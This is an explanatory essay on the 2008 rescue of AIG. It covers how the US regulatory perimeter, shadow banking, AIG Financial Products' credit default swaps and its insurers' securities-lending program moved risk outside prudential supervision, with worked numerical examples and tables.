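# AIG, shadow banking and risk that moves outside regulation: the record of 2008 and the comparison with AI

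## What is a regulatory perimeter, and who supervised whom in American finance before 2008?

On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer that was about to run out of cash. The government took a 79.9% stake in return. AIG had over $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers in more than 130 countries, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010). The Federal Reserve Board (2008) explained that a disorderly failure of AIG could add to the fragility of financial markets and raise borrowing costs. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury later increased their help to a peak commitment of $182.3 billion, of which they had paid out at most $141.8 billion at any one time, according to the Congressional Research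 Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. The government eventually recovered the money with a cash gain of about $23.1 billion, which does not account for the full economic cost of the help.

Insurance is closely supervised in the United States, and AIG owned more than 70 insurance companies that answered to state regulators. The losses that brought down the group came mostly from a subsidiary that dealt in financial contracts outside insurance law and from a program that lent out securities belonging to the state-regulated insurers. The trouble therefore arose both inside and outside the reach of insurance supervisors, much as it did for supervisors across American finance before the crisis.

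### The perimeter

A regulatory perimeter is the legal line between the firms or activities that a set of rules covers and those it does not. *Fenceposts Without a Fence* (Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang, 2023) describes the perimeter around American banking as a "legal cordon" made of two kinds of law. One kind grants a privilege, usually through a charter that lets a company carry on the business of banking. The other sets conditions on that privilege by limiting what the company may do and subjecting it to a program of examination and enforcement. A firm outside the perimeter has neither the privilege nor the conditions, though it still has to obey ordinary commercial law.

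A regulatory perimeter can follow activities instead of charters. In Britain, HM Treasury (2026) defines the perimeter by the financial services that a firm may provide only with a regulator's authorization. The American perimeter before 2008 depended much more on the type of company. A national bank and a state-licensed mortgage company could make the same loan to the same family, but federal examiners routinely inspected only the bank's books.

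### Why banks and insurers have supervisors

Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. Depositors can ask for their money today, but borrowers may take years to repay, and the bank may get a poor price for its loans if it has to sell them quickly. This mismatch makes banks vulnerable to runs, in which short-term creditors rush to withdraw their money before others do.

The economist Douglas Diamond, who built the standard model of bank runs with Philip Dybvig in 1983, gives a worked example in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007). In it, 100 depositors each put $1 into a bank, which promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. The bank buys assets that will be worth $2 for every dollar invested if it holds them to the end, but only $1 if it sells early. If 25 depositors need their money early, the bank sells $32 of assets to pay them.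 The other $68 grows to $136, which pays each of the remaining 75 depositors about $1.81.

Now suppose the depositors expect many withdrawals. Once a depositor expects 57 or more of the 100 to withdraw, leaving early pays more than waiting. If 79 withdraw, the bank owes them $101.12 but has only $100, so those who waited get nothing. A bank that would have paid everyone can therefore fail just because its depositors expect each other to leave, even if none of them believes its assets are bad.

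Governments insure deposits so that depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. But as Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* explains, a bank whose depositors no longer watch it can take larger risks without fear of setting off a run. The insurer, and ultimately the public, would bear the loss. This is the main case for prudential supervision, which is oversight intended to keep a financial firm solvent and able to pay. *The Perimeter of Financial Regulation*, a 2009 paper by International Monetary Fund staff (Carvajal, Dodd and colleagues), lists the usual tools of this supervision, which include inspections, minimum holdings of capital and of easily sold assets, and powers to intervene early.

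A capital requirement sets the minimum share of a bank's loans that must be funded with its owners' money. A bank might have $100 of loans, funded with $92 of borrowed money and $8 from its owners. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the owners' stake shrinks to $3 and the depositors lose nothing. If the loss is $10, the loans are worth $90, the bank still owes $92, and it is insolvent. The requirement gives depositors and their insurer a cushion, but it also makes growth expensive, because if $8 is the minimum, the next $100 of loans requires another $8 from the owners.

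American financial firms differed widely in how much capital they held to absorb losses. At the end of 2007 the five largest bank groups held on average about $13 of assets for each dollar of capital, while the five largest investment banks, which dealt in securities and took no ordinary deposits at the parent company, held between $26 and $34. *Financial Regulation* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, gives these ratios. A fall of nearly 8% in the value of the assets wipes out the owners at 13 to 1, while a fall of 3% is enough at 34 to 1.

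Since owners' money is costly, firms also have a motive to put assets where the capital requirement does not apply. Rearranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while the economic risk stays the same is called regulatory arbitrage. After regulators adopted new capital rules in the late 1980s, some large banks began to set up separate legal entities to hold assets that would have needed more capital on the banks' own books. One large bank reported over $1 trillion in such entities at the end of 2007. The assets in these entities fell under a lighter rule, but much of the risk stayed with the banks. When the entities could no longer borrow, many banks took the assets back, some because they had promised to and others to protect their reputations.

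Insurers are supervised for somewhat different reasons. A customer pays premiums now for a promise that may fall due decades later, and can hardly check in the meantime whether the company will be able to keep it. The state commissioners who oversee insurers work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and in its *The U.S. National State-Based System of Insurance Financial Regulation* (2013) they put the protection of policyholders "first and foremost." An insurer needs a commissioner's approval to pay an extraordinary dividend or make certain transactions with its affiliates. It files detailed accounts in a uniform format. If its capital falls below a level that varies with its risks, the commissioner has to act. If the insurer still fails, other insurers pay its policyholders through a guaranty fund, up to limits that state law sets.

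These protections cover the insurance company and its customers, but not its parent company or the banks that trade with a sister company.

### Who supervised whom

Congress and the states built this system piece by piece over 150 years, often just after a crisis. By 2008 almost a dozen federal agencies and hundreds of state ones shared responsibility for financial supervision. The table lists the supervisors relevant to the events of 2008, with GAO's approximate numbers.

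| Supervisor | Firms it covered | Nature of the oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Nearly 1,700 national banks | Charters, examinations, capital |
| Federal Reserve | Bank holding companies; nearly 900 state-chartered banks | Examinations, capital, emergency loans to banks |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Over 5,200 state-chartered institutions; backup powers over every bank it insured | Deposit insurance, examinations |
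| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | About 820 thrifts (savings banks that lend mainly for housing) and the companies that owned thrifts | Charters, examinations, oversight of parent companies |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities dealers, exchanges, investment funds and advisers | Disclosure and conduct; a voluntary program for the largest investment banks |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures exchanges and their members | Market integrity |
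| Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two federally chartered mortgage buyers | Safety and soundness |
| State insurance commissioners (up to 55 jurisdictions) | Insurance companies | Solvency and treatment of policyholders |
| State licensing agencies | Mortgage brokers and lenders not owned by banks | Licenses and consumer law, with the Federal Trade Commission enforcing federal consumer law |

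Only some of these bodies were responsible for keeping firms solvent, and the SEC mostly was not. The Congressional Research Service's *Who Regulates Whom?* points out that federal securities law has traditionally relied on disclosure and that the SEC generally has no authority to prevent excessive risk taking. From 2004 the SEC supervised the parent companies of the largest investment banks, but only because they had volunteered, and it could do little to a firm that ignored it except remove the firm from the program. The SEC also could not lend to these firms in an emergency, whereas the Federal Reserve could lend to banks.

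The arrangement had become harder to run since 1999, when the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act allowed banks, securities firms and insurers to join in a single group. Each business line kept its own regulator, but nobody was responsible for assessing the risk that a few large groups, or all of them together, posed to the financial system.

### Pools, layers and swaps

Three inventions moved mortgage risk across these lines. The oldest is securitization. A lender makes home loans and sells them, and a financial firm pools thousands of these loans in a separate legal entity. The entity sells bonds to investors and pays them from the homeowners' monthly payments. The lender gets its cash back and can lend again. It has also passed on the risk that the borrowers will stop paying, so it has more reason to care about the number of loans than about their quality.

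The bonds are usually cut into layers that bear losses in a fixed order, from the bottom up. Here is an invented pool of $100, with losses of 5% and of 30%:

| Layer | Size | Loss if the pool loses $5 | Loss if the pool loses $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-senior | $75 | $0 | $5 |
| AAA | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| Middle (rated around BBB or A) | $9 | $1 | $9 |
| Bottom (unrated) | $4 | $4 | $4 |

A 5% loss eliminates the bottom layer and a ninth of the middle layer's value, while the other investors lose nothing. A 30% loss eliminates everything below the super-senior layer, including bonds with the highest credit rating, and about 7% of the super-senior layer itself. Investors in the bottom layer earn more interest than those at the top because they take losses first.

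The middle layers were hard to sell, so bankers bought them from many different pools and combined them into a new pool, which they again cut into layers. This was a common kind of collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, though CDOs can hold other debts too. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, recounts in *The CDO Machine* (2011) that most of the new bonds got AAA ratings although the layers behind them were rated mainly BBB or A. The argument was that diversification made the new bonds safer, because if one mortgage pool went bad, the others probably would not.

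The middle layer in the table is worth nothing once its pool has lost 13%. If a CDO consists wholly of such layers and every pool behind it loses 13% at once, all of its assets are worthless, and so is its super-senior layer. Actual CDOs held a mixture of layers from pools that did not all do equally badly, so the example overstates the case. But mortgage securities did fall in value together in the nationwide housing slump, and the example shows how a layer that looked safer than AAA could then fail.

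Investors who wanted more safety could buy a credit default swap (CDS), whose seller promises, for a regular fee, to cover the loss if a named debt defaults. A seller that has covered the super-senior layer in the table owes nothing in the mild case and $5 in the severe one. A seller that has covered a $75 super-senior layer of the CDO just described may owe the full $75. The contract works like insurance, but American law did not treat it as insurance, and the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 exempted it from regulation by the SEC and the CFTC. The face value of the debts covered by such swaps grew from a little above $6 trillion in 2004 to nearly $58 trillion by the end of 2007, according to Bank for International Settlements figures reported by GAO. Examiners looked at a commercial bank's swaps because it was a bank, but no rule on the swap itself required its seller to hold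 capital.

### What no prudential supervisor covered

Swaps and other contracts traded off exchanges were one large area outside prudential rules. Hedge funds, which are private investment pools for institutions and the wealthy, were another, with no capital requirement and no legal limit on borrowing. Mortgage companies not affiliated with a bank were subject to state licensing and consumer law, but not to the routine federal oversight that banks had. The separate entities that banks set up to hold assets had very light capital rules, if any, and many of them funded long-term securities with debt due within months. Investment banks also relied on short-term loans from other institutions, with securities as collateral. All of these short-term borrowers had the mismatch in Diamond's example, without the deposit insurance that keeps it from causing a run.

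Bank-like lending on these terms is usually called shadow banking. Carvajal and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly $10 trillion for its assets in late 2007, about as much as the banks had. That total includes the investment banks, which had some regulation, so it overstates the assets that were wholly unsupervised.

The same IMF staff paper lists the reasons officials used to give for keeping the perimeter narrow. They argued that creditors and trading partners would keep unregulated firms in check, and that only certain firms, above all banks, could endanger the whole system, because they took deposits and ran payments. They also believed supervisors could catch risks elsewhere by watching the banks that lent to everyone else. Wider rules, they said, would be costly, hold back innovation and make it harder for markets to spread risk. Six months after the AIG rescue, the IMF staff judged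 that experience had gone against this reasoning in important respects, although they expected a wider perimeter to open new opportunities for arbitrage.

AIG was neither clearly inside nor clearly outside the regulatory perimeter. State commissioners supervised its American insurers and looked at the parent company only as far as it affected them. The SEC had dealings with several subsidiaries but regulated neither the parent nor AIG Financial Products, the unit that sold the swaps. The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised the parent, only because AIG owned a small savings bank that the agency had chartered in 2000. Accounts differ on how far the agency's authority reached. The Congressional Research Service treats it as responsible for overseeing AIG Financial Products. The Congressional Oversight Panel, relying on a conversation with the agency, reports that the agency examined the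 unit but had no authority over the swaps. The panel still held that the agency had the power and the duty to make the parent company reduce its risk, and had failed to use that power.

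## How did AIG come to insure half a trillion dollars of debt outside insurance rules?

AIG Financial Products (AIGFP) opened in 1987 as a dealer in financial contracts. Its great advantage was the credit rating of its parent, AIG, which guaranteed what AIGFP owed. AIG had held Standard & Poor's top rating, AAA, since 1983. Buyers of protection against default need a seller who will still be able to pay in a bad year, and few firms could match AIG on that. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that only four other financial companies had a AAA rating from Standard & Poor's in 2005, the year AIG lost its own.

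The rating also let AIGFP borrow more cheaply than the banks it competed with, and its customers accepted looser terms on collateral, the cash a party to a contract hands over to secure its promise. AIGFP entered its first credit default swap in 1998, with JP Morgan. It began covering pools of corporate debt in 2000. In 2003 or 2004 (accounts differ) it added multi-sector CDOs, which mixed several kinds of debt but consisted largely of bonds backed by mortgages. Its operating income rose from $131 million in 1994 to $949 million in 2006. In 2007 it lost $11.5 billion, about twice what it had earned from 1994 through 2006.

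By the end of 2007, AIGFP had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt. McDonald and Paulson (2015) point out in *AIG in Hindsight* that selling a swap has the same economic result as borrowing money to buy the debt it covers. The swaps did not appear on AIG's balance sheet, which showed about $11 of assets for each dollar of its owners' money. Counting the covered debt as if AIG had bought it raises that figure to nearly $17.

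### Why the swaps did not count as insurance

New York's insurance law defines an insurance contract as one that pays out on a chance event that would harm a "material interest" of the buyer. A homeowner, for example, has such an interest in the house not burning down. In 2000 the state's Insurance Department was asked whether a credit default swap is insurance if the seller must pay even when the buyer has suffered no loss. The department's lawyers said it was not, because the payment did not depend on a loss.

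Eric Dinallo, who became the state's insurance superintendent in 2007, thought the question was clever. He told Congress that it covered only "naked" swaps, whose buyers do not own the underlying debt (Dinallo, 2008, *Hearing to Review the Role of Credit Derivatives in the U.S. Economy*). The firms that posed the question had taken care not to ask about "covered" swaps, whose buyers own the debt and lose money if it defaults. The market nevertheless took the answer as a ruling on all swaps. By 2008 the department had changed its position and regarded covered swaps as insurance.

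The legal case for the original answer is stronger than Dinallo allowed. A blog post, *CDS Are Not Insurance Contracts* (2012), argues that a standard swap pays the same amount to a bondholder and to a speculator, and that neither has to prove a loss. On that view, the contract's terms determine whether it is insurance, regardless of what the buyer owns. Dinallo focused on the buyer's position, so on his reading a bank that bought a swap from AIG on loans it owned had bought insurance.

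In December 2000, two years after Brooksley Born, then head of the futures regulator, raised the question of regulating swaps, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. The Act exempted swaps from federal regulation, apart from the SEC's power to pursue fraud. It also overrode state laws against gambling and "bucket shops," businesses that took bets on the prices of shares or commodities without buying any. New York had made running a bucket shop a felony in 1909, and Dinallo thought that law read like a description of a naked swap.

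After the crisis, people still disagreed about who had put AIG's swaps outside insurance rules. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had concluded that deregulation barred the states from regulating them. But New York believed it still had authority over the covered swaps. On September 22, 2008, six days after the rescue, it announced that it would regulate them from the following January, then shelved the plan in November because federal rules seemed to be coming. If New York was right, part of the regulatory gap came from a state agency's answer to a narrow question, which the agency could have revisited at any time over the next eight years.

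### What insurance law would have required

New York has separate rules for companies that guarantee debts. The current statute, New York State Senate's *Limitations*, allows only a corporation licensed for the purpose to sell such guarantees. The company's own funds and reserves must equal at least 1/150th of the investment-grade asset-backed debt it guarantees, with higher fractions for riskier debt. A company that exceeds the limits has 30 days to submit a plan for reducing its exposure, and the superintendent can order it to stop selling new guarantees. A companion provision, New York State Senate's *Contingency, loss and unearned premium reserves*, also requires the company to build up a contingency reserve for losses in bad economic times.

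These amounts are small compared with AIG's losses. AIGFP had covered $78 billion of multi-sector CDOs, and 1/150th of that is $520 million. AIG lost more than $30 billion on this coverage.

The statute also limits the exposure to any single security. AIGFP had about 117 multi-sector trades, so the average one covered roughly $670 million. The statute would count at most a ninth of a guarantee that size, or $74 million, and the amount counted may not exceed a tenth of the company's funds and reserves. The guarantor would therefore need up to $740 million in funds and reserves. A well-funded company could pass this test on all 117 trades and still fail if they all went wrong together.

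Supervision did not keep the existing debt guarantors safe either. Dinallo recalled that credit default swaps had been a major factor in their troubles too, and that his department had to deal with those companies before it turned to AIG. The biggest change under insurance law would probably have been to the form of AIG's promise. An insurer pays after the customer has suffered a loss, but AIGFP had promised in many of its contracts to hand over cash as soon as the market price of the debt fell far enough, even if every borrower was still paying on time.

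### What the $527 billion covered

AIG's swaps fell into four groups, which did very unequal damage.

| Debt covered | Amount at the end of 2007 | Main purpose for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $230 billion | Lower capital requirements |
| Prime home mortgages | $149 billion | Lower capital requirements |
| Corporate debt and pools of corporate loans | $70 billion | Protection against default |
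| Multi-sector CDOs | $78 billion | Protection against default |

European banks were the main buyers in the first two groups, which total $379 billion. Under Basel I, the international capital agreement of 1988, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of its assets, with each asset first multiplied by a risk weight. The weight was 100% for a loan to a company, 50% for a home mortgage, and 20% for a claim on another bank in a developed country. A bank could therefore reduce the capital it needed by getting another bank to guarantee its loans.

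According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, the lending bank in these deals split a pool of loans into a junior layer of 8%, which took the first losses, and a senior layer of 92%, which AIG covered. The table applies the Basel I weights to $100 of loans, assuming that the bank kept the junior layer and that its supervisor treated that layer like any other loan.

| | Company loans | Home mortgages |
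|---|---|---|
| Capital needed without a swap | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| With a swap: on the $92 senior layer | $1.47 | $1.47 |
| With a swap: on the $8 junior layer | $0.64 | $0.32 |
| Total with a swap | $2.11 | $1.79 |
| Capital freed | $5.89 | $2.21 |

The saving depends heavily on how much capital supervisors required for the junior layer. Requiring a full dollar for each dollar of that layer would have eliminated the saving. But if all $379 billion of swaps had followed the pattern in the table, they would have lowered the banks' capital requirements by roughly $18 billion. The banks could spend part of the saving on AIG's fee and use the rest to lend more. Edward Liddy, who ran AIG after the rescue, called the business a "balance sheet rental."

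The 20% weight applied because the seller was Banque AIG, a subsidiary of AIGFP that French authorities regulated as a bank. Banque AIG used matching contracts to pass all the risk to AIGFP, which had no capital requirement. The lending banks still got the benefit of a regulated guarantor.

AIG recorded a loss of only $379 million on these swaps in 2008, or 0.1% of the amount covered, and it expected the banks to cancel them once the newer Basel II rules applied. The danger was that AIG's failure would hurt the banks that had bought them. On the weekend before the rescue, a memo inside the Federal Reserve Bank of New York listed a jump in European banks' capital requirements among the reasons to lend to AIG, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* (2011).

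Almost all of the losses came from 125 of AIGFP's roughly 44,000 contracts. These covered multi-sector CDOs and made up about 3% of the total by face value.

### What AIG had promised to pay, and when

AIGFP covered only the super-senior layers of these CDOs. To decide how much protection it needed below its layer, it used a model built by Gary Gorton, a finance professor and AIGFP consultant. The model started from the credit ratings of the bonds in the CDO, lowered some of those ratings, and assumed a recession worse than any since the Second World War. *AIG in Hindsight*, an earlier version of McDonald and Paulson's study from 2014, reports that AIG set its layer so that the model showed no losses with 99.85% confidence.

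But the model estimated only the risk of default, not the securities' market price. Andrew Forster, who ran AIGFP's asset desk from London, made this clear in *Testimony of Andrew Forster Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Forster, 2010). The amount of collateral AIG owed depended on the securities' market price, the CDO's credit rating and AIG's own credit rating.

Collateral terms varied by customer, and some contracts required none. The Royal Bank of Scotland could demand collateral for any fall in value, while the French bank Société Générale had to wait for a fall of 8%. Goldman Sachs had 44 contracts covering $17.09 billion, with a threshold of 4% as long as AIGFP's rating stayed in the AA range. On the usual reading of such a clause, AIG owed collateral only for the part of the loss above the threshold, which was $684 million for Goldman's contracts. The table shows the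 collateral AIG would have owed Goldman, assuming that a downgrade cut the threshold to zero.

| Fall in the securities' value | Loss on $17.09 billion | Owed with the 4% threshold | Owed after a downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.51 billion | Nothing | $0.51 billion |
| 10% | $1.71 billion | $1.03 billion | $1.71 billion |
| 40% | $6.84 billion | $6.15 billion | $6.84 billion |

The first two rows also show why AIG and Goldman fought over prices. If AIG thought the securities had lost 3% and Goldman thought 10%, AIG would conclude that it owed nothing and Goldman would ask for over $1 billion. The last column shows the effect of a downgrade, which could cost AIG up to $684 million on these contracts even if the price of the securities did not change. AIG would need that cash just when lenders had become less willing to supply it.

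McDonald and Paulson add that the thresholds worked like a loan. When the securities had lost value and AIG had not yet paid, the customer was in effect lending AIG the difference, and a downgrade made that loan due.

### The decision to stop selling

Standard & Poor's took away AIG's AAA rating in March 2005, after the board forced out the longtime chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, during an accounting investigation. S&P lowered the rating again in June. Greenberg later argued that AIG should have left the multi-sector business then, because customers could now demand more collateral. The Congressional Oversight Panel's staff found no evidence that he had pressed for this at the time, when he was still a large shareholder. According to McDonald and Paulson, AIG wrote more than half of all its swaps after the two downgrades.

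In July 2005 Forster asked whether AIGFP should pay more attention in its modeling to interest-only loans, borrowers with low credit scores, and pools concentrated in a few regions. He also wondered whether it was careful enough in checking the managers who could replace a CDO's assets. Over the following months he and several colleagues became convinced that lenders were lowering their standards for new mortgages. Around the end of 2005 AIGFP decided to stop covering CDOs with subprime mortgages, meaning loans to borrowers with weak credit, and it told the market in February 2006. It still completed the deals already under way.

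The staff did not apply the same doubts to the swaps they had already sold. Joseph Cassano, who had run AIGFP since 2002, said in *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) that the group considered a hedge and decided that the decline in lending standards had not affected the older loans. AIGFP bought a few hedges in 2006, but they were far too small for a book of more than $70 billion. Forster conceded that, in hindsight, hedging early that year would have been prudent, but said it would have contradicted the credit analysis the whole business relied on.

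This reasoning left out a point Forster had raised in July, that many of the CDOs had managers who could replace old assets with new ones. Newer mortgages therefore kept entering pools that AIGFP had approved earlier. By September 2008, about 26% of the multi-sector book was securities from 2006 and 2007, the worst years, including a few later deals without subprime loans. Subprime and other below-prime mortgages made up 37% of that part, so about a tenth of the multi-sector book was the kind of debt AIGFP had decided to avoid. AIG's credit staff knew that managers could make these changes, but the Congressional Oversight Panel saw no sign that this knowledge much affected how the staff judged the risk.

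AIGFP had not hidden the trades from its parent. Cassano said they went through a credit officer's review, then Gorton's model, then approval by AIG's own credit risk committee, followed by monthly, quarterly and yearly checks. But he and Forster described reviews that concentrated on whether the securities would default. AIGFP chose a model for their market value only in September 2007, after customers had begun to ask for collateral.

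### From the first calls to the downgrade

Goldman sent its first collateral call in July 2007, and at least nine other banks followed over the next few months. In a conference call on August 9, AIG told investors for the first time that it had covered multi-sector CDOs. Cassano said on the call that he could hardly imagine "losing $1 in any of those transactions."

When the parties disagreed over price, the contracts called for asking other dealers what they would pay. By the fall hardly anyone was trading the securities, so the dealers had no market price to report. AIGFP and its customers bargained instead, often settling on a sum somewhere in between without agreeing on what the securities were worth. Cassano said that all the banks that had made the largest collateral calls reduced them steeply as a result, and that none of them declared AIGFP in breach while he was there.

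In December 2007, after the first collateral calls, AIG's chief executive, Martin Sullivan, told investors that the chance of an economic loss was "close to zero." The outside auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers, then objected to the way AIGFP valued its swaps. AIGFP had adjusted its estimate on the assumption that a swap had lost less value than the securities it covered. In February 2008 the auditors ruled that it lacked adequate evidence for this adjustment, which greatly increased the reported loss. They also found a "material weakness," a flaw in internal controls serious enough to let significant errors into the accounts. AIG had too few people to check the valuations, and information about them did not reliably get from AIGFP to the parent company. Cassano replied that the auditors had known about the adjustment since late November and had not objected until mid-January. He left his post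 soon afterwards.

Calls kept growing through 2008, as McDonald and Paulson's figures for the multi-sector swaps show.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

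On September 15, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three major rating agencies downgraded AIG, and the total collateral demanded from it rose by $8.6 billion. Société Générale alone asked for another $5.5 billion. The loss of the 8% threshold on its $18.64 billion of contracts could explain only about $1.5 billion of that increase, so lower prices or other contract terms must have contributed.

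### The rescue and Maiden Lane III

Despite its size, AIG could not raise the cash it needed. Its regulated insurers held most of the assets that it could have sold quickly, and their supervisors restricted transfers to the parent and to AIGFP, which protected policyholders but left the group short. AIG's securities lending program also had to return $5.2 billion of cash on September 15 alone. The New York Fed asked JPMorgan Chase and Goldman to organize a loan from a group of banks, but after Lehman's bankruptcy the banks chose to keep their cash rather than lend it.

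The Federal Reserve provided its $85 billion credit line the next day. It charged 8.5 percentage points above a standard interbank rate on what AIG borrowed, and 8.5% on what AIG left unused. AIG's borrowing under the line peaked at $72 billion in October.

The loan did not stop the collateral calls, because the swaps were still in force. In November the New York Fed set up a company called Maiden Lane III to buy the CDOs from AIG's customers and cancel the swaps. The New York Fed lent it $24.3 billion and AIG put in $5 billion, which would absorb the first losses. The customers ended up with the full face value of about $62 billion, in three parts:

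- $18.5 billion of collateral that AIG had posted before the rescue
- $16.5 billion of collateral that AIG posted after the rescue
- $26.8 billion that Maiden Lane III paid for the securities

McDonald and Paulson object to press reports that treated the whole sum as a gift from taxpayers. The banks would have kept the first part even if AIG had gone bankrupt, and the third part was the estimated market value of what the banks sold. The second part was a clear benefit of the rescue.

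It is harder to say whether the banks needed that help. AIG still owed $11.4 billion on September 16, $10 billion of it to six banks. The shortfall did not exceed 8% of owners' capital at any of the six. Restoring their earlier ratio of capital to assets through asset sales, however, would have meant selling $312 billion in a market that was already falling, by McDonald and Paulson's rough calculation. The Congressional Oversight Panel criticized the government for not making its help conditional on discounts from AIG's customers. Timothy Geithner, who led the New York Fed at the time, maintained that only payment in full could stop a panic.

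### Were the securities "money good"?

Cassano liked to call the securities "money good," a trader's term for debt that will pay in full. He held to this after the crisis, testifying in 2010 that there would have been "few, if any, realized losses" if the government had left the swaps in place. On this view, prices had fallen because there were too few buyers, and they would have recovered.

Some of the later record supports him. AIG made its first payment for an actual default on these swaps, $15 million, only at the end of 2008. Maiden Lane III bought the securities at 47% of face value, collected $17.1 billion in interest and principal, and sold what remained for $22.6 billion, mostly in 2012, for a return of 35%. The typical security earned 14 percentage points more than a benchmark made up mainly of AAA subprime bonds, so prices in late 2008 do seem to have been too low.

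The securities did not pay in full, though. McDonald and Paulson followed 146 of the 155 securities up to October 2014 and found write-downs (permanent cuts to the principal investors will get back) on 59% of them. The write-downs totaled $9.9 billion, or 12% of the original face value. The buyers in 2012 also paid only about half of face value, and a price that low four years after the panic is hard to explain by a temporary lack of buyers.

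These figures are estimates because CDO issuers do not report write-downs before the debt matures. The researchers worked them out from the bonds inside each CDO, and the results depend a good deal on the method. The 2014 version of the study put write-downs at almost 4% for all the securities in Maiden Lane III and a sister company that bought mortgage bonds from AIG's insurers, while the numbers in the 2015 version work out at nearly 8%. The final total is likely to be higher, since about a third of the principal was still outstanding in 2014 and senior layers take their losses last.

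If the 12% applied evenly to the $62 billion of swaps that Maiden Lane III ended, AIG's share of the losses would have been around $7 billion by 2014. That is far above "few, if any," but far below the $30 billion or more that AIG lost. Much of the gap between $7 billion and $30 billion reflects prices that later recovered or losses that had not yet occurred. McDonald and Paulson caution that even with hindsight nobody can say how much of a price fall came from a lack of buyers and how much from expected defaults, particularly because government support affected both.

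Cassano has a fair case on some other points. AIGFP stopped covering new subprime deals while other firms were still expanding, and AIG's senior management had approved the deals it kept. The Los Angeles Times' *Former AIG exec defends his actions* reported that he told the inquiry he would have negotiated "a much better deal for the taxpayer." Nobody can test that claim, although the Congressional Oversight Panel also thought the government had given up bargaining power. His central argument would fail even if the securities had paid in full, because AIGFP had agreed to hand over cash when their market price or AIG's credit rating fell, and AIG did not have enough cash to survive until the securities matured.

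## How did AIG's state-regulated insurers lose $21 billion by lending out their bonds?

Like AIG's swap unit, its life insurers had promised cash they might not have. For years they had lent out their bonds in return for cash, and a sister company had put most of that cash into securities backed by mortgages and consumer debt. In September 2008 the borrowers wanted their cash back, when hardly anyone would buy those securities. The life insurers lost about $21 billion on the program that year, although state regulators supervised them.

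### How a bond loan works

A life insurer holds bonds for years to pay future claims, and it can earn a little extra by lending them. In a typical loan, a bank or securities dealer borrows a bond worth $100 and gives the insurer $102 in cash. The insurer keeps its right to the bond's interest. It invests the $102, pays the borrower part of the return, called a rebate, and keeps the rest. When the loan ends, the borrower gives back the bond and the insurer gives back the $102.

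Some borrowers need a particular bond and accept a low rebate to get it. According to Peirce (2014), *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, AIG's borrowers mostly wanted a good return on their cash from a safe partner. AIG wanted cash to invest. Its profit therefore depended on what it bought with that cash.

Suppose AIG earned 5.5% on the $102 and paid a rebate of 5.2% (both rates are invented). That leaves about 31 cents a year, which AIG split equally between the insurer and the sister company that ran the program. If the investments lose a tenth of their value, the loss is $10.20, or about 33 years of that income before the split, and the borrower is still entitled to $102.

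### What AIG did with the cash

Lenders usually keep this cash in short-term investments that they can sell quickly. McDonald and Paulson compare AIG's choices with the averages from a 2007 survey of lenders.

| Investment of the cash, 2007 | AIG (year end) | Survey average |
|---|---|---|
| Securities backed by mortgages or consumer debt, including CDOs | 65% | 33% |
| Corporate bonds | 19% | 42% |
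| Cash and short-term investments | 16% | 25% |

Nearly all of AIG's bond loans ran for one month. At the end of 2007 almost 14% of them ran for a single day, so those borrowers could have taken back most of AIG's ready cash overnight. AIG relied on borrowers to renew their loans, as a bank relies on depositors to keep their money in.

The program had become riskier in stages. AIG's guidelines allowed it to put up to 50% of the cash into asset-backed securities in 1999, 66% in 2003 and 75% from December 2005. Nearly all of these securities had to be rated AAA, but that rating did not mean AIG could sell them quickly.

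The program also grew, from less than $30 billion at the end of 2003 to $88.4 billion in the third quarter of 2007. By then AIG had lent out 19% of its American life insurers' assets, while MetLife, another active lender, never lent out more than 10%.

AIG's investment department sped up its purchases of mortgage-related securities after 2005, as the swap unit was deciding to stop covering subprime debt. The company's chief risk officer, Robert Lewis, later described the arrangement as a compromise in which the credit committee shared its worries about mortgage lending and the investment department could keep buying, up to a limit, if it chose only the best securities. In November 2007 AIG's auditors told management that one part of the company had been cutting its subprime exposure while others increased theirs, which suggested that nobody was weighing the risk for the group as a whole.

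### The run

The lending program ran into trouble in August 2007. Managers stopped buying long-term securities and looked for cash to repay any borrowers who ended their loans. Selling the mortgage securities would have meant losses, so AIG sold only those that would bring little or no loss and lent out more bonds. Peirce reports that the program grew from $70 billion in August to a peak of $94 billion in October, as AIG used cash from new loans to repay earlier borrowers.

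Borrowers knew that AIG needed them, and they asked for better terms. AIG raised the rebates it paid for their cash until they exceeded what it earned on that cash. It also accepted less cash for each bond, first 100% of the bond's value, then 98% and 95%. By September 2008 Credit Suisse was handing over 80% and Barclays 73%. If AIG failed, a borrower that had paid $80 for a $100 bond could sell the bond for more than it had paid. At 80%, AIG had to lend $127.50 of bonds to raise the $102 that a $100 bond had once brought in.

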